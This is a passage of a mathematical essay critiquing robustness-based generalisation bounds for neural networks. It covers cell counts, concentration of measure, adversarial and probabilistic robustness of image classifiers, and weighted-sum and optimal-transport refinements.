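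$$T\le\beta(\ln n)^{1/\alpha}+\frac{C(e-1)\beta}{\alpha}+\ln(1/\delta).$$

For example, suppose each cell is 9.5% less likely than the one before, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=10$. With a million training examples and $\delta=0.01$, at most about 144 cells are occupied, whether there are a thousand cells or a trillion.

In another of their examples, only $p$ of the $d$ input coordinates vary much. With cells of width $\nu$, there are of order $(2/\nu)^{d+1}$ cells, but only of order $(2/\nu)^{p+1}$ are occupied. If $d=20$, $p=2$ and $\nu=0.2$, roughly 1,000 of the $10^{21}$ cells are occupied. With a million training examples and a largest loss of 1, counting only the occupied cells reduces the uncertainty term from about 37 million to 0.67.

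### What the experiments counted

Kawaguchi and colleagues divided the images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and five other image sets in three ways and compared $K$ with the number of occupied cells. Since $\epsilon(S)$ was the same in the old and new bounds, the experiments tested only the uncertainty term.

In slides on the paper, Kawaguchi and colleagues describe popular image sets as very sparse and suggest that they lie on low-dimensional surfaces. With ten intervals per pixel, the grid has $K = 10^{784}$ cells, and the 60,000 MNIST training images can occupy at most 60,000 of them. But $\ln K$ is about 1,805, so the new uncertainty term exceeds 1 unless at most three cells are occupied. Two handwritten digits nearly always differ by more than 0.1 in some pixel, so most images probably have a cell to themselves. If they all do, the uncertainty term falls from about $5\times10^{389}$ to about 3,700,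 but the bound is still vacuous.

The second division reduced each image to three numbers and cut the range of each into ten intervals. This gives 1,000 cells, although a figure caption lists 100. On every real data set, fewer than 30 cells were occupied. For $n=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the old term is 0.153. The new term is 0.197 with 29 occupied cells, and is smaller than the old one only with 17 or fewer. Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that their bounds are significantly tighter for all three divisions, but a count below 30 doesn't establish this.

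So few cells were occupied because each of the three numbers is a weighted average of all the pixels, with random positive weights. For an image with hundreds of pixels, all three are close to its average brightness. The cells therefore group images mainly by brightness, and a 3 shares a cell with an 8 that uses about as much ink. Splitting the cells by label as well would still leave thousands of images of the same digit in each large cell, and a network with any appreciable error rate will probably get some right and some wrong. That makes $\epsilon(S)=1$, so the bound is vacuous despite its small uncertainty term.

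The third division used images without their labels. For all but the smallest data set, Kawaguchi and colleagues set aside 5,000 labelled training images, used the rest as centres, and assigned each labelled image to its nearest centre. On MNIST this gives 55,000 cells. The 5,000 labelled images can occupy at most 5,000 of these, far fewer than $K$. But the new term is below 1 only if they occupy at most 32, which is very unlikely.

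### Which uncertainty term is smaller?

Than and colleagues used a more realistic number of cells for ImageNet, choosing 10,000 validation images at random as centres and assigning each of the 1,281,167 training images to its nearest centre. If every cell is occupied and $\delta=0.01$, Xu and Mannor's uncertainty term is about 0.10. Kawaguchi and colleagues' simpler term is about 1.04, which alone makes the bound vacuous. Their term is smaller than Xu and Mannor's only if at most 153 of the 10,000 cells are occupied. In general, it is smaller when the occupied share of the cells is below roughly $1/(4.2\ln(2K/\delta))$.

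The more detailed version of the newer term, which uses the average loss in each cell, is smaller for accurate networks. If the network misclassifies 20% of new images in every cell, and the cells hold equal numbers of training images, the term is about 0.14. However, estimating the average losses requires additional data.

A result from two years earlier removes $K$ altogether. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, study how well observed frequencies match true probabilities when there may be infinitely many outcomes. Applied to cells, their theorem implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

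$$\frac12\sum_i\Big|p_i-\frac{n_i}{n}\Big|\le\sqrt{\frac Tn}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A limit on half the total difference is enough for a robustness bound. The cells whose shares are too small account for exactly half of the total, and only they can make the expected loss higher than the shares suggest. (For the same reason, one could halve Xu and Mannor's uncertainty term, to about 0.05 here.) With the ImageNet numbers, the three terms compare as follows:

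| Occupied cells | Term with $\sqrt K$ | Term with $\ln K$ | Term without $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.104 | 0.280 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.104 | 1.039 | 0.093 |

Even the term without $K$ is slightly above 1 if every training example has its own cell. A sharper inequality could help only a little, because Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for 60,000 examples in 60,000 different cells, half the total difference is at least 0.15 with 99% probability. These differences might still not affect a particular network's loss, but one cannot prove this from the counts alone.

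### The conflict over cell size

Shrinking the cells until they contain no mistakes lowers the robustness term, but it also leaves fewer training examples in each cell, which raises the uncertainty term. Xu and Mannor's uncertainty term falls below 0.1 only if the cells average at least about $2\ln 2/0.1^2\approx139$ training examples each. Suppose a network errs on 1% of new examples, evenly across the cells. Then 139 independent new examples from one cell include at least one mistake with probability $1-0.99^{139}$, or about 75%.

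| Average examples per cell | Uncertainty term | Chance of a mistake among that many new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 5% |
| 35 | 0.20 | 30% |
| 139 | 0.10 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 99.996% |

Halving the uncertainty term, as described above, would bring it down to 0.1 with 35 examples per cell, but it would not resolve the conflict. One faulty occupied cell makes $\epsilon(S)=1$, and with 1,000 cells and five new examples from each, the chance of finding no mistakes is about $10^{-22}$. These calculations understate the problem, because the supremum covers every point in a cell, not just the sampled ones.

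Concentrating the mistakes in a few cells doesn't help either. Suppose a network fits all its training examples and $\epsilon(S)=0$. Its loss is then 0 throughout every occupied cell, so all its mistakes lie in empty cells. If its error rate is 1%, the empty cells must have a combined probability of at least 1%.

If cells are equally likely and contain $m$ training examples on average, the empty cells have a combined probability of about $e^{-m}$. Suppose a network is wrong 1% of the time and all its mistakes fall in empty cells. Those cells must then have a combined probability of at least 1%, so $m$ can be at most 4.6. Xu and Mannor's uncertainty term is then at least 0.55, or 0.27 if halved, so even in this case the bound cannot certify an error rate below 27%.

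### Fitting cells to clusters of data

A better approach is to put cells where the data are. Suppose photographs form tight clusters, and a network gives the same, correct answer throughout each cluster. With one cell per cluster, there are few cells, and the loss doesn't vary among the real photographs in any of them. A grid with the same number of cells might cut through some clusters and combine parts of others, putting photographs from both sides of a decision boundary in the same cell. Than and Phan describe the same trade-off for a related bound, where finer divisions capture more local detail but occupy more cells. They also say that the most useful divisions follow the geometry of the data.

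Clustering reduces the number of cells without making them small. If each image is assigned to its nearest cluster centre, every possible image falls in some cell, including noise patterns that no camera would produce. The supremum covers the network's behaviour on those images too, unless the theorist can exclude them from the space of examples.

Like any other cells, clusters must come from data other than the training set, unless the bound includes a correction. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore used separate unlabelled images. The correction for choosing among 1,000 divisions prepared in advance is negligible. With the ImageNet numbers, it raises Xu and Mannor's uncertainty term by less than 0.0001.

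The correction is much larger if the centres are training images. There are about $e^{58{,}500}$ ways to choose 10,000 centres from the 1,281,167 training images. For any one choice, the other 1,271,167 images are independent of the cells, so Xu and Mannor's theorem applies to them. Covering every choice at once requires dividing $\delta$ by the number of choices, which raises the uncertainty term from 0.10 to 0.32. Using 10,000 separate unlabelled images as centres avoids this increase.

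## Why accurate networks err close to almost every input

Ordinarily trained image networks have many sensitive regions. Such a network can classify 19 photographs in 20 correctly and still misclassify some nearly identical copy of every one of the 20. This limits what any repair of the bound can achieve. Fitting cells to clusters would help most if the sensitive regions were few, as in the example with one faulty cell in a thousand. Weighting each cell's robustness level by its share of the training examples also gains little if nearly every level is 1.

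### How far accuracy falls

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. The table shows three of these methods for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. For the "under attack" column, AutoAttack, a standard set of attack programs, searched for a small change to each test image that would make the network err. The noise columns give the share of randomly perturbed copies that the network classified correctly, counting only copies of images that it classified correctly without noise. The noise level is the maximum change to any pixel value.

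| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Right under noise of 0.03 | Right under noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise added | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

These are test images, whereas the robustness term concerns the surroundings of training examples. Zhang and colleagues also report the gap between training and test accuracy under a somewhat weaker attack. For the ordinary network, both the test accuracy and the gap were 0.0, so practically every training image also had an error nearby. The adversarially trained network scored 49.46% on test images and about 74.5% on training images.

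Suppose each cell includes all the images within the attack's reach of its training examples. For the ordinary network, $\epsilon_i$ is 1 in practically every occupied cell. Splitting the cells by label doesn't change this, because the altered image keeps its label. For the adversarially trained network, up to a quarter of the $\epsilon_i$ would be 1 even if every training image had a cell to itself. Larger cells make this worse. In Than and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 cells, most of a ResNet18's training images were in faulty cells even without an attack.

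Adversarial training also reduces accuracy, here by 11 percentage points. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, found that training against stronger perturbations narrowed the gap between training and test loss but made the networks less accurate. The networks' outputs varied less from image to image, which left more test images near a decision boundary, some of them on the wrong side. A bound on expected loss doesn't improve if the training loss rises by more than the gap shrinks.

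### How a rare error can be near everything

In high dimensions, a set of small probability can lie near almost all points, so a network's errors can be both rare and close to almost every image.

Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent draws from the standard normal distribution, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A classifier errs whenever the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The errors fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A typical input has a first number near 0, so its nearest error is about 2.33 away. The input's length is about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$, so changing it by about 4% of its length can cause an error. Two typical inputs, by comparison, are about 78 apart. An error lies within 4.65 of 99% of inputs.

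Among all sets with a given probability under this distribution, a half-space has the fewest inputs within any given distance of it. So for every classifier with a 1% error rate, however its errors are arranged, at least half of the inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. The typical distance for a half-space grows slowly as accuracy improves, reaching 4.75 at an error rate of one in a million and 6.0 at one in a billion.

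These distances don't depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of a typical input grows with it. If inputs had three numbers instead of 3,072, a typical input would have a length of about 1.7, so a change of 2.33 would be larger than the input.

### Theorems for spheres, cubes and other spaces

The general phenomenon is called concentration of measure. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use a version of it called isoperimetry. A distribution in $d$ dimensions is isoperimetric with constant $c$ if every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

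$$\Pr\{|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\}\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

The distance from an input to the nearest error has Lipschitz constant 1, because moving the input changes that distance by at most the length of the move. (The distance can be capped to keep the function bounded.) The distance must therefore be close to its mean for nearly all inputs. It is 0 for misclassified inputs, so if these make up 1% of the total, the mean can't be far above 0. For the normal distribution above, where $c=d$, the inequality limits the mean to 3.26, compared with a true value of 2.33 for the half-space.

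In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied networks that had to tell apart two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. They showed that on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt n$, where $p$ is the accuracy, $n$ the dimension and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a given error rate, this average distance is largest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In 500 dimensions with 99% accuracy, the bound is about 0.10.

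A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Sixty more networks of three designs all had average distances to an error close to the theoretical maximum for their error rates, so on this problem the networks were about as robust as their accuracy allowed.

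A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies every point correctly only if each of 500 coefficients lies in a certain range. After training on a million points, 325 were outside the range, but the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. The coefficients that are too high and too low average out for a random point, but an attacker can move the point in a direction where they don't. With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in the range and the errors disappeared, so the theorem applies only while some errors remain.

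Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from this class is either misclassified or within distance $r$ of an image that the classifier assigns to another class, with probability at least

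$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.$$

Here $U$ is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution over all possible images. If the class is spread evenly, $U=1$ and the formula gives 99.97% at a distance of 1. For comparison, opposite corners of the space are 55 apart when images have 3,072 pixel values.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves the most general theorem. Let $A_b$ be the set of inputs within distance $b$ of a set $A$, and let $\rho(b)$ be the largest probability that can remain outside $A_b$ when $A$ has probability at least 1/2. If a classifier's error rate exceeds $\rho(b_1)$, more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of an error.

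More than half of the probability lies within $b_1$ of an error. To prove this, suppose that the inputs further than $b_1$ from every error had a probability of at least 1/2. By the definition of $\rho$, all but at most $\rho(b_1)$ of the probability would lie within $b_1$ of those inputs. The errors have a probability greater than $\rho(b_1)$, so at least one error would lie within $b_1$ of such an input, which is a contradiction. By the definition of $\rho$ again, all but at most $\rho(b_2)$ of the probability lies within $b_1 + b_2$ of an error.

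This argument does not depend on a particular shape of space or measure of distance. For example, if the 3,072 numbers in an image were independent, whatever their distributions, and the error rate were 1%, then for at least 99% of images, changing at most 169 of the numbers would be enough to produce an error.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and photographs are not spread evenly among possible images, so the theorems can guarantee nothing useful about them. Suppose that a class uses only half of each pixel's range but is otherwise evenly spread. Then $U=2^{3072}$, and Shafahi and colleagues' formula guarantees nothing at distances below about 18.4, even though two random images of this class are about 11 apart.

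If the images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space, $U$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface with slight random noise before applying the theorem, but $U$ may still be enormous. The theorem is also weak when attack size is measured in the usual way, by the largest change to any pixel. At a typical limit of 8/255, its lower bound on the probability is negative even with $U=1$.

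Shafahi and colleagues also show that dimension alone isn't the cause. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST image with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions but only doubles distances, including the size of the smallest change that fools a network. CIFAR-10 images have slightly fewer dimensions than these enlarged digits, yet networks trained on them were much easier to fool. They attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

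Gilmer and colleagues showed that the geometry of MNIST allows errors to be much farther from the images than a neural network's errors are. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so a half-space of errors placed far out along the direction of greatest variation can contain 1% of the images while staying far from the rest. The average distance to their half-space was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average, about a fifth as far.

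Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, made the comparison for CIFAR-10. They covered dense clusters of images with boxes, treated everything outside as a hypothetical error region, and searched for the region that grew least when they added all images within a given distance. One region held 5.94% of the test images and grew to 18.13% when they allowed changes of 8/255 per pixel. For a closer comparison with a leading adversarially trained network of the time, they looked for a region of about the same size as its error set:

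| | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| Hypothetical error region | 14.22% | 29.21% |

The comparison shows that errors don't have to be as close to the inputs as they are, so concentration can't explain the difference between 29% and 53%. It doesn't show how to build a more robust network, because nobody knows whether a learning algorithm could find a classifier with this error region.

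Another reason to doubt that concentration is the whole explanation is that the theorems start from errors that have some probability under $P$, while an altered photograph may be an image that $P$ could not produce. A network could classify every real photograph correctly and still err on images very close to each one, and the supremum in $\epsilon_i$ counts those errors too.

I think the geometric account removes the apparent paradox of an accurate network erring close to almost every input. It shows that a low error rate is no evidence that errors are far away. For real networks, the distance varies from one network to another and has to be measured.

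### Measuring the largest change

An attack gives a lower limit on the largest change in loss within a region, because it finds one point where the loss is high. The usual method repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and brings it back whenever it leaves the region. Under 0-1 loss, one successful attack near a correctly classified training example shows that $\epsilon_i = 1$, its maximum. A failed attack doesn't show that $\epsilon_i$ is less than 1. Zhang and colleagues tested a network trained to do well on the worst of several noisy copies of each image. Its accuracy was 41.79% under a ten-step attack, 33.45% under a twenty-step attack and 0.0% under a different attack.

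*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoAttack as a common remedy for such unreliable comparisons, because the user has no settings to choose. AutoAttack is still a search and can miss the worst possible change, so the true worst-case accuracy can be lower than AutoAttack's figure.

Formal verification proves an upper limit on the loss at every point in the region. One way is to track the range of each unit through the network. For example, a small network might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so this method gives an upper limit of 2 for the sum. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never active together. Considering negative and positive inputs separately gives the exact answer.

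Each ReLU unit in a larger network can be active or inactive. Once these states are fixed, the network is linear and its largest output is easy to compute, but $N$ units have up to $2^N$ combinations of states. Exact computation is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Verifiers therefore compute looser bounds or handle only small networks and regions. More and colleagues note that tight global Lipschitz constants are also hard to compute for deep networks.

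A successful attack can prove that a robustness bound is vacuous, but the bound can be both valid and useful only if it uses an upper limit that covers every occupied cell.

### What share of a neighbourhood is misclassified?

Probabilistic robustness replaces the search for the worst point with a random draw. For an input $x$ with label $y$, it is the probability that the network still answers $y$ after random noise $v$:

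$$\Pr\nolimits_v\{h(x+v)=y\}.$$

The ordinary ResNet18 in the first table averaged 97.64% on this measure at a noise level of 0.03, but its accuracy under attack was 0.0%. The half-space example shows how both can be true. An attacker can cause an error by moving a typical input a distance of 2.33 straight towards the errors. Random noise spreads over all 3,072 directions, so noise of length 10 typically moves the input only about 0.18 towards or away from them. To have a 1% chance of causing an error, the noise would need a length of about 55, the same as the input's.

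An average over images can hide a few on which the network does badly, so Zhang and colleagues also counted the correctly classified images for which at least 99% of noisy copies are still classified correctly. The share was 89.82% for the ordinary network and 98.01% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training generally improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for it, although those methods kept more accuracy on images without noise.

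Probabilistic robustness resembles the average sensitivity of a cell, but it uses noise that the tester chooses instead of new examples from $P$. If a network is right on all the training examples in a cell, the cell's average sensitivity is the probability of an error on a random new example there. Noisy copies of a photograph aren't a sample of the photographs that the network will receive, so a robustness score of 97.64% doesn't imply an average sensitivity of 0.0236.

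(von Berg and colleagues average in another way. Their generalisation bound uses the mean distance from an input to the decision boundary, where earlier margin bounds used the smallest. It still takes a worst case over a class of models, and it assumes isoperimetry.)

### What the worst case is right for

An average over $P$ is the wrong measure when an adversary chooses the input. A spammer who finds one wording that passes a filter can send it a million times, however improbable it was under $P$ before the attack. A supremum accounts for such inputs because it doesn't weight them by probability.

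The supremum within each cell also protects against a change in the distribution after training. Suppose new examples come from a distribution $Q$ that gives each cell the same probability $p_i$ as $P$ did, but may rearrange the examples within a cell in any way. Let $b_i$ be the model's average loss under $Q$ in cell $i$. Every loss in an occupied cell is within $\epsilon_i$ of the loss on each training example there, so $b_i-t_i\le\epsilon_i$. Splitting the gap into a frequency part and a within-cell part, as before, gives

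$$L_Q(h)-L_S(h)=\sum_i\Big(p_i-\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)b_i+\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}(b_i-t_i)\;\le\; M\lambda+\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\epsilon_i.$$

The limit $\lambda$ on the cell counts does not depend on the model or on $Q$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, the inequality holds for all such distributions at once. It requires only the weighted sum of the $\epsilon_i$, which Than and colleagues use in one of their bounds, not the maximum $\epsilon(S)$.

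The earlier classifier errs only on a tenth of one cell in a thousand. If all the new examples in that cell move to the faulty tenth, its error rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. The weighted sum is also about 0.001, so it is large enough to account for the shift. The weighted average sensitivities add up to only 0.0001, so they would underestimate the effect by a factor of ten.

Some attacks are shifts of this kind, and von Berg and colleagues likewise describe adversarial robustness as a special case of coping with a shifted distribution. If an attacker receives a random photograph and may alter it only within its cell, the altered photographs follow a distribution with the same cell probabilities. The inequality then limits the share of photographs that the attacker can make the network misclassify. For the ordinary ResNet18, with cells that include every alteration the attack allows, the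 weighted sum is close to 1. The bound is correctly vacuous here, because an attacker can make the network misclassify almost every photograph.

If the shift can also change the cells' probabilities, all new examples might land in the worst cell. Xu and Mannor's bound does not cover this case, even though it uses the maximum $\epsilon(S)$, because it starts from the training loss, which averages over cells. Suppose a classifier is always wrong in one of 1,000 equally likely label-split cells and always right in the others. Then $\epsilon(S)=0$, and with a million training examples the bound on the error rate is about 0.038, but the error rate is 1 if every new example falls in the bad cell. The maximum does give a guarantee for a model with zero training loss, whose loss can't exceed $\epsilon(S)$ anywhere in an occupied cell.

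## Replacing the worst case by weighted sums and averages

If new examples come from the same distribution as the training set, a bound on expected loss does not need a supremum's protection against distribution shift, so some of the worst-case steps in Xu and Mannor's proof are unnecessary. The smallest change keeps the supremum within each cell but no longer applies the worst cell's value to all the others. Larger changes replace that supremum with an average, which tightens the bound but makes it depend on the unknown distribution $P$.

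### Setting exceptions aside

Xu and Mannor relaxed their own definition in the paper that introduced it. They call an algorithm pseudo-robust if the robustness condition holds for $\hat n$ of the $n$ training examples, while the rest may break it. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L_P(h_S)-L_S(h_S)|\le\frac{\hat n}{n}\,\epsilon(S)+M\,\frac{n-\hat n}{n}+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

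where $\epsilon(S)$ now covers only the $\hat n$ examples that satisfy the condition. The proof is the same as before, except that it allows the loss to change by $M$ around each exception. No two losses between 0 and $M$ can differ by more than that. One can choose the exceptions after training, because the inequality for the cell counts does not involve the model.

This fixes some of the earlier failures. In the one-dimensional problem with a decision boundary at 0.537, about 100 of the 10,000 training examples lie in the region that the boundary crosses. Treating them as exceptions lowers the bound from 1.269 to 0.279. It also helps when a classifier's margin is large around most, but not all, of its training examples. In the unit-square example with 50 cells, a margin of a little over 0.2 around every training example gave a bound of 8.9%. If 200 of the 10,000 examples lie closer to the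 boundary, the bound rises only to 10.9%.

*Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* uses pseudo-robustness for a different kind of exception, training inputs that fall outside a bounded set. It needs these exceptions because the robustness argument requires a bounded input space, but many statistical models can produce arbitrarily large inputs. The paper assumes that inputs outside the set are rare.

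Each exception still counts as a loss of $M$, and $M$ also multiplies the uncertainty term. In the spike example, where the loss can reach 100, setting aside the 1,000 training examples in the spike's cell reduces the robustness term from 100 to 0.1 but leaves an uncertainty term of 3.7. A second theorem by Xu and Mannor avoids this by bounding a percentile of the loss instead of its mean, so that the exceptions and the uncertainty term shift the percentile rather than add to the loss. For the spike, the 95th percentile of the loss on new inputs is at most the 98.8th percentile on the training set, which is 0. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model makes no error on at least 95% of new inputs, but it doesn't limit the size of the remaining errors.

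### Three bounds from one decomposition

Than and colleagues prove three bounds for a single trained model $h$. With $U$ for the uncertainty term and all sums over occupied cells, they are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Cell-weighted:}\quad & L_P(h)\le L_S(h)+\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,\epsilon_i+U\\
\text{Average-sensitivity:}\quad & L_P(h)\le L_S(h)+\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,\bar\epsilon_i+U\\
\text{Local-average:}\quad & L_P(h)\le \sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,a_i+U
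\end{aligned}$$

All three follow from the split of the generalisation gap into a frequency part and a within-cell part. The training loss is the weighted sum of the cells' average training losses $t_i$, so adding it to the within-cell part cancels them:

$$L_S(h)+\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}(a_i-t_i)=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,a_i.$$

The expected loss is exactly this sum plus the frequency part. Replacing the frequency part with its upper limit $U$ gives the local-average bound. The other two bounds then follow from

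$$\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}a_i\;\le\;L_S(h)+\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\bar\epsilon_i\;\le\;L_S(h)+\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\epsilon_i\;\le\;L_S(h)+\epsilon(S).$$

All three inequalities come from the derivation of the original bound. The average sensitivity bounds $a_i-t_i$. The first worst-case step replaces this average with the largest change in each cell, and the second replaces that with the largest change in any occupied cell.

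Under 0-1 loss, one can calculate how much the average-sensitivity bound gives away. A random training example and a random new example have different losses if the model is wrong on exactly one of them, so $\bar\epsilon_i=t_i(1-a_i)+(1-t_i)a_i$. Adding $t_i$ gives

$$t_i+\bar\epsilon_i=a_i+2t_i(1-a_i).$$

The average-sensitivity bound therefore exceeds the local-average bound by at most twice the training error rate. For example, suppose a model errs on 20% of both training and new examples in every cell. Ignoring $U$, the local-average bound is 0.2, the average-sensitivity bound is 0.52 and the cell-weighted bound is 1.2. The true gap is zero, but the sensitivity is high because every cell contains a mix of right and wrong answers.

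If the model fits all its training examples, then $t_i=0$ and the two average-based bounds are equal. This contradicts Than and colleagues' claim that the local-average bound is strictly lower whenever the loss varies within a cell.

The classifier with one faulty cell in a thousand does fit its training data. It errs on a tenth of that cell, has an error rate of 0.0001, and learned from a million examples. With Xu and Mannor's uncertainty term of 0.0374, the bounds are:

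| Bound | Training loss plus within-cell term | Complete bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the maximum over cells | 1 | 1.0374 |
| Cell-weighted | 0.001 | 0.0384 |
| Average-sensitivity | 0.0001 | 0.0375 |
| Local-average | 0.0001 | 0.0375 |

Weighting the cells makes the bound useful. Averaging within cells then hardly changes the bound, because the uncertainty term already makes up nearly all of it. Averaging matters much more when most cells contain a few errors, because the cell-weighted term is then close to 1 however rare the errors are.

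Than and colleagues state their bounds with the uncertainty term from Kawaguchi and colleagues, which is about 0.29 here because all 1,000 cells are occupied. The published cell-weighted bound is therefore 0.29, compared with 0.038 for the pseudo-robustness bound from 2010. The more detailed version of the newer uncertainty term adds only about 0.00002 to the local-average bound, but calculating it requires the unknown local average losses.

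### How new is the cell-weighted bound?

Than and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier study had significantly improved the robustness term. This is wrong under the 0-1 loss they use for their image classifiers, because their cell-weighted term then equals the earlier pseudo-robustness term.

To see this, take a cell with $\epsilon_i=0$. No training example in it has a different loss from any other point of the cell, so all its training examples satisfy the robustness condition with $\epsilon(S)=0$. A cell with $\epsilon_i=1$ contains a point where the loss is 0 and another where it is 1. Every training example in that cell differs from one of these points, so every one is an exception. The share of exceptions is therefore

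$$\frac{n-\hat n}{n}=\sum_{i:\,\epsilon_i=1}\frac{n_i}{n}=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,\epsilon_i.$$

For continuous losses, the cell-weighted term can be substantially smaller than the pseudo-robustness term. Suppose 90% of training examples are in cells where the loss changes by at most 0.01, 9% are in cells where it changes by at most 0.1, and 1% are in cells where it changes by 1, the largest possible loss. The cell-weighted term is 0.028. Pseudo-robustness uses a single threshold for all the non-exceptions, and its term is 0.109 whether that threshold is 0.01 or 0.1.

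The cell-weighted term can also be larger than the pseudo-robustness term. Suppose the loss in a single cell ranges from 0 to 1, and that 99 of 100 training examples have a loss of 0.5 while the other has a loss of 0. The example with zero loss makes $\epsilon_i=1$, so the cell-weighted term is 1. With pseudo-robustness, that example can be an exception and the threshold for the others can be 0.5, which gives 0.505. Averaging each training example's own largest change in loss also gives 0.505 here, and this average is never higher than either of the other two terms. It appears as an intermediate line in the proofs by Xu and Mannor and by Than and colleagues.

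Xu and Mannor's proof of their main theorem uses the weighted sum of local average losses, then this average of largest changes, before replacing everything with $\epsilon(S)$. Much of the later improvement comes from stopping the proof at one of these earlier steps. The 2018 workshop paper on ensemble robustness had also proposed averaging sensitivity over training examples. Than and colleagues add a clear statement of the bounds for one trained model, the average-sensitivity bound, and a test of all three bounds on large networks.

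### Local slopes and optimal transport

If we can't find the largest change in loss within a cell directly, we can use a local Lipschitz constant to bound it from above. *Instance-Dependent Generalization Bounds via Optimal Transport* (Hou, Kassraie and colleagues, 2023) combines such constants with a measure of how densely the training examples fill each cell.

Optimal transport is the study of how to rearrange one distribution into another with the least movement. For example, suppose the training inputs are 0.2 and 0.8, each with half of the total probability, and new inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Spreading the half at 0.2 evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the half at 0.8 evenly between 0.5 and 1, moves the probability an average distance of 0.13. If the loss has Lipschitz constant 2, the average losses on training and new inputs can differ by at most 2 × 0.13 = 0.26.

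Hou and colleagues apply this idea within each cell. Let $\Lambda_i$ be the trained network's Lipschitz constant in cell $i$ and $w_i$ the width of the cell. Let $\Lambda$ be a Lipschitz constant for the whole input space and $w$ the width of the widest cell. For inputs with $d$ coordinates and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, their bound on $L_P(h)-L_S(h)$ is

$$C\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,\frac{\max(1,\Lambda_i)\,w_i}{n_i^{1/(d+1)}}+\max(1,\Lambda)\,w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}+M\max\Big\{\sqrt{\frac Kn},\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}\Big\},$$

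where $C$ depends only on $d$. The sum limits the expected effect of moving probability within the cells, and it uses only local constants. Unlike the cell-weighted term, it shrinks as more training examples fall in fixed cells, because new examples then tend to be closer to old ones. With 1,000 examples in a cell, the factor $n_i^{-1/(d+1)}$ is 0.1 for two-dimensional inputs but 0.998 for a CIFAR-10 image. Hou and colleagues also prove a version in which $d+1$ becomes the dimension of a smooth surface that contains the data.

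The middle term, which allows for the transport cost being higher than expected, still contains the global constant $\Lambda$. With a million examples, $\delta=0.01$ and cells of width 0.01, this term is 0.024 if $\Lambda=1{,}000$ and about 24 if $\Lambda=1{,}000{,}000$, even if the network is that steep only on a tiny part of one cell. More data or smaller cells reduce the term, so it loosens the bound less than $\epsilon(S)$ does. But the theorem also requires $\Lambda$ to hold for every network that training might return, so $\Lambda$ is still a worst case over networks.

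Than and colleagues correctly criticise this global constant. Their objection to the $\sqrt{K/n}$ term, which grows with the number of cells, is weaker, because with 1,000 occupied cells and a million examples this term is 0.032, compared with 0.29 for the uncertainty term in their own bounds. Their summary of the result leaves out the factor $n_i^{-1/(d+1)}$. The omission makes almost no difference for raw images but a large one for low-dimensional data.

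A 0-1 loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, so for two-class problems Hou and colleagues replace it with the ramp loss. With labels $-1$ and $+1$ and a network output $f(x)$, the ramp loss is

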